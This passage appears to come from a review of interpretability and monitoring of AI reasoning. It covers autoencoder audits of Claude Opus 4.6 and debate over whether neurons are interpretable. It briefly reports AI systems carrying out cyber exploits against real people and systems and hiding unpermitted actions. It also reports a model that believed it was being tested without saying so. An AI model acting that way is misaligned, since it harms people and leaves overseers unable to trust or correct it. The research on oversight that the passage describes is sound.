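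Lindsey gives several reasons for the similar change Anthropic announced a year later. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and they can't wait for a full account of its mechanisms.

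Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its findings with independent methods.

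Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, but not directly for being faithful. They are useful when an auditor finds something in them and can check it another way. An auditor who finds nothing has no figure for how much the descriptions might have missed, so a safety case could cite them much more easily as evidence of a problem than as evidence that there isn't one.

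Some researchers think the outlook for complete explanations is better than these changes suggest. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presents a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The early image network InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that researchers can study networks directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

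If this is right, the first step of a proof or a mechanistic estimate could take much less work. The next step is to work out how the neurons combine, which the second team's account of the networks that compose shuffles did not fully explain.
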